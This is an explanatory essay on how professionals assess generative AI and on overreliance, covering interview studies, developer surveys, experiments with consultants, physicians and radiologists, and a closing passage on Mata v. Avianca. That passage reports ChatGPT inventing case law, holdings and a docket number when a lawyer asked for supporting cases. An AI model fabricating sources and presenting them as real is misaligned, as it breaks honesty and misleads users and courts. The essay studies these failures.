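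*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem among workers with real clients, based on interviews with 27 people at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. They usually found it harder to make a draft safe to send than to produce it, because the tools were weak on local regulations and markets, handled local languages and accents badly, and produced unconvincing pictures of African people and places. Workers looked up local sources, rewrote passages or switched tools, and gave up on AI when fixing a draft took more effort than it was worth. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problems. But the interviews date from July to October 2023, and newer models have probably fixed some of these faults.

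### How easily errors show

Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior software developers in Brazil, whom they found through personal contacts and LinkedIn. The interviewees described delegating work to AI when they could check the result. "I only use AI for things I already know how to do," said one. They delegated page layouts, automated tests and simple database operations, but kept for themselves decisions about a system's overall structure and its business rules, such as how a bank calculates a fee.

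One developer broke the rule by letting AI write business logic he did not understand for a financial project. The client noticed the error, and the team had to reverse the work. The interviews are weaker evidence that the other participants always followed the rule. Nearly all participants said AI makes people dependent, and nearly all denied that this had happened to them, so they may also have overestimated how carefully they check AI's work. Three worked under deadlines or targets that assumed they would use AI, which leaves less time for checking.

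People in all of these groups complained that the tools lacked context, and they often complained about generic output too. Some staff at the software company found the design tool geared to consumer apps and poorly suited to their internal engineering tools. Workers in Kenya and Nigeria rewrote drafts to sound like themselves.

The burden of checking differs between professions because it depends on how errors are found. An interface designer sees a cut-off label on a button at a glance. A programmer can run the code, although code that runs may still break the client's rules. A radiologist cannot tell from the wording whether a diagnosis is right, and has to look it up. Radiologists might therefore complain more than designers even if their tool makes fewer mistakes. Complaints can also be too rare, since people don't report errors they haven't noticed.

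### Philosophers who rated AI blind

Errors are even harder to identify in philosophy, where experts disagree about what a good answer is. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025. Each year the participants gave interviews and filled in a questionnaire on their attitudes. They also rated answers to philosophical questions from one to five, without knowing whether each came from a language model or from one of 11 philosophers with doctorates or professorships. The participants had written the questions and designed the marking scheme.

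| Year | Model | Average score, AI | Average score, philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2023 one professor called ChatGPT "a sophisticated parrot". A year later most participants accepted it as an assistant for tasks such as collecting definitions. In 2025 their attitudes became more negative again, even as they rated the AI higher in blind ratings. They now objected that a machine has no life of its own and so no real philosophical problems.

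The ratings cannot settle that objection, but they count against the narrower claim that AI cannot write anything original, because participants rated the AI's answers 3.8 for originality and the philosophers' 3.6. That difference is small, and the study has serious weaknesses. The researchers had not finished their statistical analysis, some participants dropped out, and each philosopher answered only one question. The raters may also have mistaken fluent prose for depth. The paper includes a chart of completion times from an experiment its methods section does not describe. The overall rise from 2.85 to 4.35 is harder to dismiss, and it fits what other tests found over those years.

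### What larger surveys add

Surveys reach far more people than interviews but depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from programmers and other technical workers, of whom about 14,300 said how far they trust AI output at work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
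| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow reports a "huge increase" in trust in AI, from 31 per cent in 2025 to more than 87 per cent in 2026, but the two surveys measured trust differently. The 2025 survey asked people to place themselves on a scale from high trust to high distrust, while the 2026 figure counts every answer that includes some trust. A programmer who trusts only what she can check might have chosen the middle of the scale in 2025, and would count as trusting AI in 2026 without having changed her mind. More usefully, the 2026 survey found that nearly half of respondents trusted AI only when they could easily check its work, much like the Brazilian beginners, and that only one in 15 trusted it with important decisions.

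According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 per cent of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, and only 20 per cent use it to release, run or repair live systems. Of all respondents, 62 per cent viewed AI favourably, rising to 71 per cent among daily users. Daily use may improve people's opinion of AI, or people who like AI may use it more. However, Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025, while the share with a favourable view fell from over 70 per cent to about 60.

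The respondents chose to take part, so they do not represent all programmers. Stack Overflow also sells its archive of answers to AI developers and offers companies a product that supplies their AI tools with trusted information. It therefore has a commercial interest in one of its headline results, that 93 per cent of respondents consider it important for AI to cite its sources.

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and to 1,488 others in summer 2023. They used quotas to match the country's adult population. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 per cent, and support for leaving decisions entirely to people rose from 18 to 26 per cent. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations surveyed.

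This is good evidence that a wave of publicity doesn't necessarily make the public more enthusiastic about AI, but it can't separate ChatGPT's effect from everything else that happened in those 17 months. The questions were about AI in decision-making, not drafting or coding, and most respondents were judging uses they had never tried. The results therefore don't show how professionals judge the tools they use, such as a lawyer's contract tool.

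Vendors pay for many workplace surveys, including a poll of 2,037 working Americans commissioned by WalkMe, which sells software that guides employees through other programs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, reports that 90 per cent of respondents felt confident using AI, but only 24.6 per cent said it works on the first try. Half had spent longer getting AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand.

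WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, interprets this as overconfidence, a problem his company has a commercial interest in solving. The figures do not establish overconfidence. A person can be right to expect a good result on the third attempt, which is when Ethan Mollick got one for his literature course. Someone who once wasted an afternoon on a difficult prompt may still have saved time over the year.

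### Pressure and concealment at work

People may tell their manager something different from what they tell a researcher in confidence. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that employees exaggerate how much AI has helped them, even when it slows them down. An executive who relies on staff reports will overestimate the tool and may set targets that produce more exaggeration.

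Executives tend to be more optimistic than employees about AI. In a 2024 survey by the freelancing site Upwork, 96 per cent of executives expected AI to raise productivity, while 77 per cent of employees who used it said it had added to their workload. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the executives were predicting and the employees were describing their experience. A new tool can add work for six months and save it afterwards. Upwork also benefits when companies decide they need outside help. In the WalkMe poll, 53.6 per cent of workers said they had felt that a senior leader did not fully understand the AI strategy they were promoting. The poll measured workers' opinions of their leaders, who may understand more than workers think.

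Executives can also underestimate how much their staff use AI. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, found in 2025 that senior leaders thought 4 per cent of employees used generative AI for at least 30 per cent of their daily work, while 13 per cent of employees said they did.

People hide some of that use. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 office professionals between December 2024 and January 2025, all of whom used AI at least weekly. Earlier research had attributed concealment to shame or a wish for status. The interviews revealed another motive, pride in removing the traces of AI. To them, if nobody could tell that a report had started as AI output, its author had shown enough expertise to fix it. But colleagues cannot learn from methods they never hear about.

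People who admit to using AI also risk losing trust. In experiments published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, managers trusted an employee's report less when they knew the employee had used AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found a similar loss of trust in 13 experiments published in 2025, and a larger one when someone else exposed the AI use. This distrust may be justified if people who use AI check their work less. But it penalizes employees who are honest about using AI, and managers who react this way will hear less about it in future.

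Concealment can seriously distort what a manager believes about AI. Suppose a team writes 100 reports with AI, of which 80 are good and 20 are poor. The poor ones are easy to recognise as AI work, and the authors of 70 of the good ones keep quiet about it. The manager knows of 30 AI reports, 20 of them poor, and concludes that AI gets two reports in three wrong when the true figure is one in five. (The figures are invented.)

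Fewer people may be admitting to hiding their use of AI or their ignorance of it. In the WalkMe poll, the share who said they had passed off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7 per cent in 2025 to 32.5 per cent in 2026, and the share who said they had pretended in a meeting to know about AI fell from 45.2 to 28.3 per cent. People may have become more open, or they may now consider an AI-assisted report their own work.

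#### Workslop

The poor reports in that example are now known as "workslop", a term that researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford popularised in the *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025. It describes AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The sender saves time, but the recipient has to work out what is missing, correct the work or ask for it again. In the researchers' survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40 per cent said they had received workslop in the past month, and recipients estimated that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with.

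BetterUp sells training that might reduce workslop, and the recipients had to guess whether AI was involved. Colleagues sent one another bad memos long before ChatGPT, and some memos of that kind are now called workslop. The recipient loses time in either case, and surveys that rely only on senders' estimates of the time AI saves leave out that loss. If a sender saves one hour and the recipient loses two, the firm loses an hour overall, even though the sender counts the document as a success.

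### Mathematicians who raised their estimate

Some professionals now worry because the tools work. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. In the survey, 69.9 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. AI had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May, and OpenAI had announced ten further advances in August. Almost everyone responded before the company posted its 722 manuscripts on 6 October.

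In their written comments, several described what AI could now do with their own work. One suspected that a model could solve entire research problems but avoided asking it to, and feared that many earlier papers could now be "one-shotted", or solved with a single request. Another described a visiting student who heard about a laboratory's unfinished work and later sent its leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. An applied mathematician, by contrast, was comfortable betting that AI would not replace people who understand several fields.

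The 69.9 per cent does not directly measure what respondents think AI can do. Some worried that universities would use AI as a reason to cut posts, and one would rather leave than do mathematics mainly by directing AI. Brandenberger and colleagues, who are early-career mathematicians themselves, stress that the survey was informal. It spread through department mailing lists and group chats, where worried people may have been more likely to respond. Still, in the comments, people with a great deal to lose from capable AI acknowledge that it is capable. This is hard for mathematicians to deny, because a proof's correctness does not depend on its origin.

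### When scepticism is good evidence

A complaint deserves most weight when it comes from someone who does the task regularly, used a current version and confirmed the error. The radiologist and the Brazilian developer knew the failures they reported were real. Many other complaints are out of date by the time they are published. Abdulhamid and colleagues' 2026 study covers tools from 2023, and Xia and colleagues' interviews were about 18 months old at publication. These studies are still useful on matters that change more slowly, such as who answers to the client, but they are poor evidence of what current tools get wrong.

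Poor setup is harder to distinguish from a weak tool. The radiologist got better answers when he repeated that the patient was a middle-aged man, so a form that always supplied age and sex might have prevented the problem. If so, the model was more capable than its first answer suggested. But supplying context takes time, and one designer in the software company's study felt that having to describe everything "defeats the purpose". Professionals who make this complaint can be right about the product they were sold and still underestimate what the same model would do in a better one.

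A threat to someone's standing can also bias their judgment. Philosophers have an obvious interest in believing that machines cannot do philosophy, though they may still be right. An executive who has committed a budget to AI and an employee whose bonus depends on using it both have reasons to see benefits. Blind rating is the best check on skeptics and enthusiasts alike.

Adika complains of a double standard in which people fuss over a tool that is wrong 1 per cent of the time and forgive colleagues who are wrong 10 per cent of the time. He sells AI software, but the point is fair, and any firm can test it by measuring both error rates on the same task. The tool could still leave more mistakes after review if its mistakes are harder to catch. At Adika's rates, colleagues get 100 of every 1,000 documents wrong and the tool gets ten wrong. If a reviewer catches 95 per cent of the colleagues'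 mistakes but only 40 per cent of the tool's, because they are so well written, five of the colleagues' mistakes remain and six of the tool's.

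## Overreliance: definition, measurement and experiments

Overreliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. If a reviewer catches 40 per cent of a tool's mistakes and accepts the rest, researchers would count each accepted mistake as overreliance. To measure it, they have to find out which outputs people accepted and whether those outputs were right. A survey about trust cannot measure overreliance, because overreliance is a behaviour.

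### From autopilots to language models

The idea of overreliance is much older than chatbots. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied how people work with machines, described two opposite failures. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when a pilot stops watching the instruments because the autopilot is on. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when a crew switches off an alarm after several false warnings. Researchers now usually call these failures overreliance and underreliance.

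A related term is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and disregard evidence against it. Doctors showed this bias long before language models existed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drug treatment in 10 per cent.

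### Counting accepted errors

Overreliance is easiest to measure when a tool gives a single answer, the user accepts or rejects it, and the researcher knows whether it was right. There are four possible results:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Two rates follow from the table:

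- overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose a tool sorts 100 business expenses for a tax return and gets 90 right. Two accountants, Ines and Tom, each accept 90 of its answers. (The people and figures are invented.)

| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 90 | 81 |
| Right outputs rejected | 0 | 9 |
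| Wrong outputs accepted | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 10 | 1 |
| Overreliance rate | 0% | 90% |
| Underreliance rate | 0% | 10% |

Ines and Tom both accepted 90 per cent of the answers, but Ines caught every error, while Tom caught no more than he would have by rejecting ten answers at random. A vendor's figure for how many suggestions users accept therefore doesn't show whether they over-rely on the tool, unless the vendor also reports which suggestions were right.

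Even these rates can mistake agreement for reliance. A doctor who has already diagnosed eczema does not rely on a tool that then suggests eczema. Many experiments therefore ask for the person's own answer first, show the tool's answer and ask for a final one. The informative cases are those where one of them was right and the other wrong. For numerical answers, researchers calculate the "weight of advice":

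weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (tool's answer − first answer)

If an accountant first estimates a tax bill at $10,000, sees the tool's estimate of $14,000 and settles on $13,000, the weight is 0.75.

These measures suit generative tools less well. A lawyer may keep the structure of an AI draft, rewrite its argument and leave in one doubtful sentence. Her long exchange with the tool may already have influenced how she sees the case. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing drafts with finished documents, recording whether users open the sources, and judging reliance by whether users achieve their goals, but each has a drawback. The amount of text a lawyer keeps doesn't show whether she was right to keep it, and a sensible decision to rely on a tool can turn out badly by chance. Planting known errors gives the clearest results, but researchers usually plant far more of them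 than a good tool would make.

### Consultants and a task built to defeat GPT-4

The best-known experiment on professionals dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied 758 staff of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) working with and without GPT-4, the most capable model at the time. About half of them developed an idea for a new shoe, a task GPT-4 was good at. In this group, those with access to GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced better answers than those without it.

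The other 373 participants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers and BCG had designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. The spreadsheet participants were given looked complete, but notes from interviews with staff contained details that changed the answer.

| Group | Right brand | Average time | Coherence score (out of 10) |
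|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The graders who scored coherence did not know the right answer. They rated the AI-assisted recommendations higher even when those recommendations were wrong, so a manager reading them would have had little warning of the error.

The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the fall in correctness can be attributed to having GPT-4. The fall does not directly measure overreliance, because about 16% of consultants chose the wrong brand without any AI. The introduction to prompting may have reduced correctness further, perhaps by making people more confident, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

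The experiment also cannot show how often consultants face such tasks, because it used only one, chosen so that the model would get it wrong. A current model would probably take the interview notes into account. But experienced people, working in their own field and with their bonuses partly at stake, did not notice that GPT-4's output was misleading, and that finding may last longer.

### Doctors given wrong advice

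*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that researchers in Pakistan ran between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the tool, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

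Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

The trial is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead doctors who have had training and are free to ignore it. But it compared good advice with bad advice and had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations brought accuracy below what people achieved unaided. A tool that is wrong in half of all cases is also much worse than any a hospital would knowingly use.

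Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a tool that made its own mistakes. They built an assistant that searches medical texts and cites them, ran it on Meta's Llama-4 Scout and gave it to 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. For each of 16 questions, the physicians gave an answer, saw the assistant's answer and sources, and could then change their own.

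Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent over 736 decisions with the assistant, even though it misled some of them. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. No group reconsidered the questions without the assistant, so some corrections may have come simply from a second look. In the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the assistant wrong, physicians gave up their own answer 17 times, an overreliance rate of about 35 per cent.

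### Insecure code

A programmer can over-rely on a tool by keeping generated code that works but contains a security hole. In 2023 Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford published an experiment in which 47 people, many of them students, worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code overall than those without it, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Assistant users who trusted it less tended to write more secure code.

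Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues reported less worrying results in another 2023 study. They asked 58 students to write a program in C, and those with a Codex-based assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10 per cent higher than those without. The choice of task probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Codex is long out of date, and current coding agents can run tests and search for security holes themselves, so neither result is a guide to how insecure AI-written code is now. But the false confidence that Perry and colleagues found could recur with any tool whose code can run despite its faults.

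### Agents and rising trust

Agents make reliance harder to observe because the user delegates a whole task instead of judging one answer. For *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired 93 freelancers in the United States with an average of 9.6 years' experience. The freelancers did work from their own occupations in 386 sessions, each with one of five agents running on models such as GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6. AI graders scored the finished work from 0 to 100.

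A good result could be due to the agent or the person, so the researchers modelled each score as a sum:

score = agent's skill + worker's skill + chance

Because many workers used several agents, the researchers could estimate the two kinds of skill separately. A worker's "skill" here means how much that person contributes when working with an agent, and it may have little to do with how good a lawyer or analyst they are.

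Seventy-six workers answered surveys before and after. Their trust that agents would complete tasks accurately without oversight rose by an average of 1.03 points in the less skilled half and 0.16 in the more skilled half. This result led Riva and colleagues to suggest that trust may grow fastest where it is least accurate.

*CollabSkill* also contains evidence that the least skilled workers may be right to trust the agent more, since it usually appears to do better without their help. The researchers had some of the agents do the same tasks alone, with instructions that an AI researcher had written. The most skilled quarter of workers beat the agent working alone in 74 per cent of comparisons, and the least skilled quarter in only 27 per cent. The gap is partly built in, since the researchers estimated skill from the same scores.

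Workers who trusted agents more at the start were not significantly better or worse at working with them, though the sample of 76 people may have been too small to detect a weak connection. Surveys and final scores also cannot show which of an agent's errors a worker saw and let through. *CollabSkill* therefore provides good evidence that experience changes trust, but only weak evidence that this change leads to overreliance.

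### Underreliance and the 106 experiments

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study lost more right answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and the assistant was right, and in 61 of them the physician did not adopt the assistant's answer. This underreliance rate of about 36 per cent was almost the same as the overreliance rate, but the physicians lost 61 right answers through underreliance and 17 through overreliance. When a tool is usually right, users have many more chances to reject good output than to accept bad output.

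An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, suggests the same problem. They randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

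The physicians may have dismissed good answers, or they may have prompted GPT-4 less effectively than the researchers did when they tested it alone. Written cases also favour the model, because somebody has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which AI did improve physicians' results, one on managing patients' care and one on diagnosis. Physicians with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone in either trial.

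People may reject good advice because they overestimate their own ability or remember a mistake the tool made. Researchers call it "algorithm aversion" when someone drops a system after seeing it make a mistake, even though it is still more accurate than they are. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians were often sceptical because a model did not show how it had gathered evidence for its diagnosis. Some of this scepticism was well founded. For a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, a model suggested a large infusion of fluid, which can be dangerous for a weak heart.

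The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. As Riva and colleagues summarise it, people with AI did better on average than people alone across 106 experiments, but significantly worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Combining people and AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI.

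A person who overrules a more accurate tool can make the results worse. In a hypothetical example, a tool gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right and a doctor working alone gets 80. The doctor rejects 20 of the tool's answers, 15 of them right and five wrong, and replaces them with her own. Even if she corrects all five errors, she also replaces 15 right answers with wrong ones, so the final score is 80. To improve on the tool, she would need to reject more wrong answers than right ones.

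The meta-analysis cannot show whether overreliance or underreliance is the greater problem, because either can make a person and a tool together perform worse than the better of the two alone. Most of the experiments also tested older systems that pick from a list of answers, and it is often clear only afterwards whether the person or the tool was better. But the result does weaken the common assumption that adding a human reviewer always makes a tool safer, as well as the opposite assumption that professionals who overrule a tool are merely being careful.

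Underreliance gets less attention partly because it rarely produces an incident. Ibrahim and colleagues used language models to label 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents, and found that the number involving overreliance rose over the decade to 2025. Such a database does not record cases where, for example, a doctor missed a disease because she ignored a correct AI suggestion.

### Does overestimating a tool cause overreliance?

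Critics of AI hype often argue that inflated beliefs lead professionals to accept bad work. The argument has three steps:

1. A professional believes the tool is more reliable than it is.
2. Because of this belief, she checks its output less.
3. Because she checks less, she accepts errors that she would otherwise have caught.

There is reasonably good evidence that marketing and product design can inflate people's beliefs about what AI tools can do. The evidence that these beliefs affect how much people check the output is weaker. Much of the public discussion of this link refers to a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, which asked 319 knowledge workers about tasks they had done with generative AI. Greater confidence in the AI was associated with less self-reported critical thinking, while greater confidence in one's own ability was associated with more.

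The survey cannot establish that confidence in AI reduces critical thinking. Lee and colleagues asked about both at the same time, so seldom checking a tool could instead lead people to trust it, because they miss its errors. The workers were also reporting on their own thinking, which people judge poorly. A third factor, such as the type of task, could also explain the whole pattern. Suppose workers use AI for 100 formatting jobs, of which they check 10 per cent, and 100 legal memos, of which they check 90 per cent. They are confident in the tool for 80 of the formatting jobs but only 20 of the memos, and confidence makes no difference to how often they check either kind of work. They would still check only 26 per cent of the tasks where they are confident, compared with 74 per cent of the others, because most of the tasks where they are confident are formatting jobs.

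- checked when confident: 8 formatting jobs + 18 memos = 26 of 100
- checked when not confident: 2 formatting jobs + 72 memos = 74 of 100

Confidence is associated with almost two-thirds less checking, but the type of task explains all of the difference. It is also sensible to check a formatting job less than a legal memo.

*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the idea that less checking leads people to accept more errors. Across six studies with 1,341 people, the researchers developed a questionnaire on how habitually people verify and question AI output. People with higher scores used more ways of checking and were better at judging whether a GPT-powered chatbot's statements were true. This too is a correlation, and careful people may simply know more. The consultants' shorter working times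 are consistent with less checking, but GPT-4 also writes quickly, so the consultants may instead have saved time on typing.

Two studies connect belief more directly with the final error. When physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study thought a source supported the assistant's wrong answer, they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they saw no supporting source, they did so in 2 of 25. But physicians already inclined to accept the answer may have been more likely to think the source supported it. Kim and colleagues' hedging experiment avoids this problem by varying the wording at random. It is the best causal evidence for the argument, though it did not test professionals at work.

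#### Rival causes

Professionals can accept errors even when they know exactly how reliable a tool is. A check is worth a professional's time when its expected benefit to her exceeds its cost:

(1 − b) × d × L > c

Here b is how often she believes the tool is right, d is the chance that a check would reveal an error, L is what an undetected error would cost her, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose the tool is right 95 per cent of the time. (All the figures are invented.)

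| Situation | b | d | L | c | Expected benefit | Checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 95% | 80% | $2,000 | $60 | $80 | Yes |
| She overestimates the tool | 97% | 80% | $2,000 | $60 | $48 | No |
| A deadline makes her time more valuable | 95% | 80% | $2,000 | $100 | $80 | No |
| The client bears half the loss | 95% | 80% | $1,000 | $60 | $40 | No |
| Errors are hard to see, or she lacks expertise | 95% | 40% | $2,000 | $60 | $40 | No |

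In each of the last four rows, she skips the check and accepts whatever errors the tool makes, but she is mistaken about the tool in only one. An employer therefore cannot tell from the number of accepted errors whether hype is to blame. People do not do this calculation at work, but it shows why correcting someone's belief about the tool may not make them check its output if the deadline stays the same.

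Expertise has the clearest support among the rival causes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent correctly when it was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong.

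Experience helped a great deal, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The system was a simulation, not a generative tool. The result also does not clearly separate expertise from belief, because a beginner who doubts her own judgment has some reason to defer to a system that has just been right ten times in a row.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that people defer more to automated advice when it is harder to verify. This fits the complaints of the radiologist and the programmers whom other researchers interviewed. The effect applies whatever the user believes about the tool in general.

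Time pressure and incentives plausibly affect overreliance, but their effect is less well tested with generative tools. The BCG consultants had a financial reason to do well, and those without AI spent longer on the task, so neither indifference nor lack of time fully explains the errors. Workers who must meet a quota of AI-assisted output could behave very differently.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 real conversations with AI. Users engaged more actively with the output as the stakes rose, and high-stakes conversations were nearly twice as long as those about the most trivial tasks. This is some evidence that people respond to stakes, and that professionals don't simply paste in whatever they receive. But important tasks are often harder and need more discussion anyway, and a long conversation can still end with the user accepting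 a wrong answer.

Overestimating a tool is a likely cause of overreliance, but people can also overrely on a tool without overestimating it. The evidence for this cause comes mainly from experiments that each test only part of the link. A stronger test would give professionals the same tool, randomly vary what they are told about its accuracy, and record how accurate they believe it is, how they check its output, and what errors remain in their finished work.

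### Fewer errors that are harder to catch

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that better models make overreliance more important to measure, because a capable system's errors look more convincing. Another view is that better models will solve the problem. A hypothetical comparison, in which the same person reviews 1,000 outputs from each of two tools, shows how both views can be partly right.

| | Older tool | Newer tool |
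|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 200 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 160 | 4 |
| Errors left in the work | 40 | 6 |
| Overreliance rate | 20% | 60% |
| True error rate | 20% | 1% |
| Error rate the reviewer sees | 16% | 0.4% |

The overreliance rate triples with the newer tool, but the finished work contains far fewer errors. A firm that looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that the tool had made its work worse.

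The reviewer's own experience also leads her to overestimate the newer tool more than the older one, because she sees four-fifths of the older tool's errors but only two-fifths of the newer one's. She might reasonably decide that catching four errors in 1,000 outputs is not worth the effort and stop reviewing. Ten errors would then remain, a quarter of the older tool's 40. The newer tool would do more harm only if each remaining error were more than four times as harmful. That is possible if the older tool mostly made arithmetic slips and the newer one occasionally recommends the wrong legal strategy.

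A trial with pathologists suggests that overreliance can do little harm when a model is accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a specialist, non-generative model that reads images of lung tissue. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations (2.3 per cent), and in 12 observations a pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting an error. Overall, diagnoses improved more often than they worsened. The trial cannot show how carefully pathologists would check the model's predictions after years of using a system that is so rarely wrong.

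Long use could also weaken the ability to catch errors. Riva and colleagues describe a trial in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant scored about 50 per cent, and the others scored 67 per cent. In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, however, the advantage was concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no average gain.

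Neither experiment shows that AI makes experienced professionals forget what they know. The programmers were new to that library, and they took the test right after a 35-minute task. The concern is greatest for people who start their careers with these tools. For example, a junior lawyer who has drafted few claims unaided may later have to approve an agent's drafts, including the rare one with a serious mistake.

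## Fabricated material in court filings and client reports

Court records contain errors that lawyers let through in paid work, whereas researchers usually plant the errors in their experiments. The records also occasionally include what those lawyers told a judge under oath about the tool.

### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

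Schwartz had practiced law for about 30 years, by his account only in state courts, and did not know this area of federal law. His firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from press reports and his family but had never used it. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) reconstructed what happened next from the chat history and the lawyers' testimony.

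Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit. It returned general descriptions of the law and the conclusion he wanted, but no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and "the chatbot complied by making them up". He received only summaries and excerpts of the decisions. One invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number and the names of real judges. The text began as a claim over a man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

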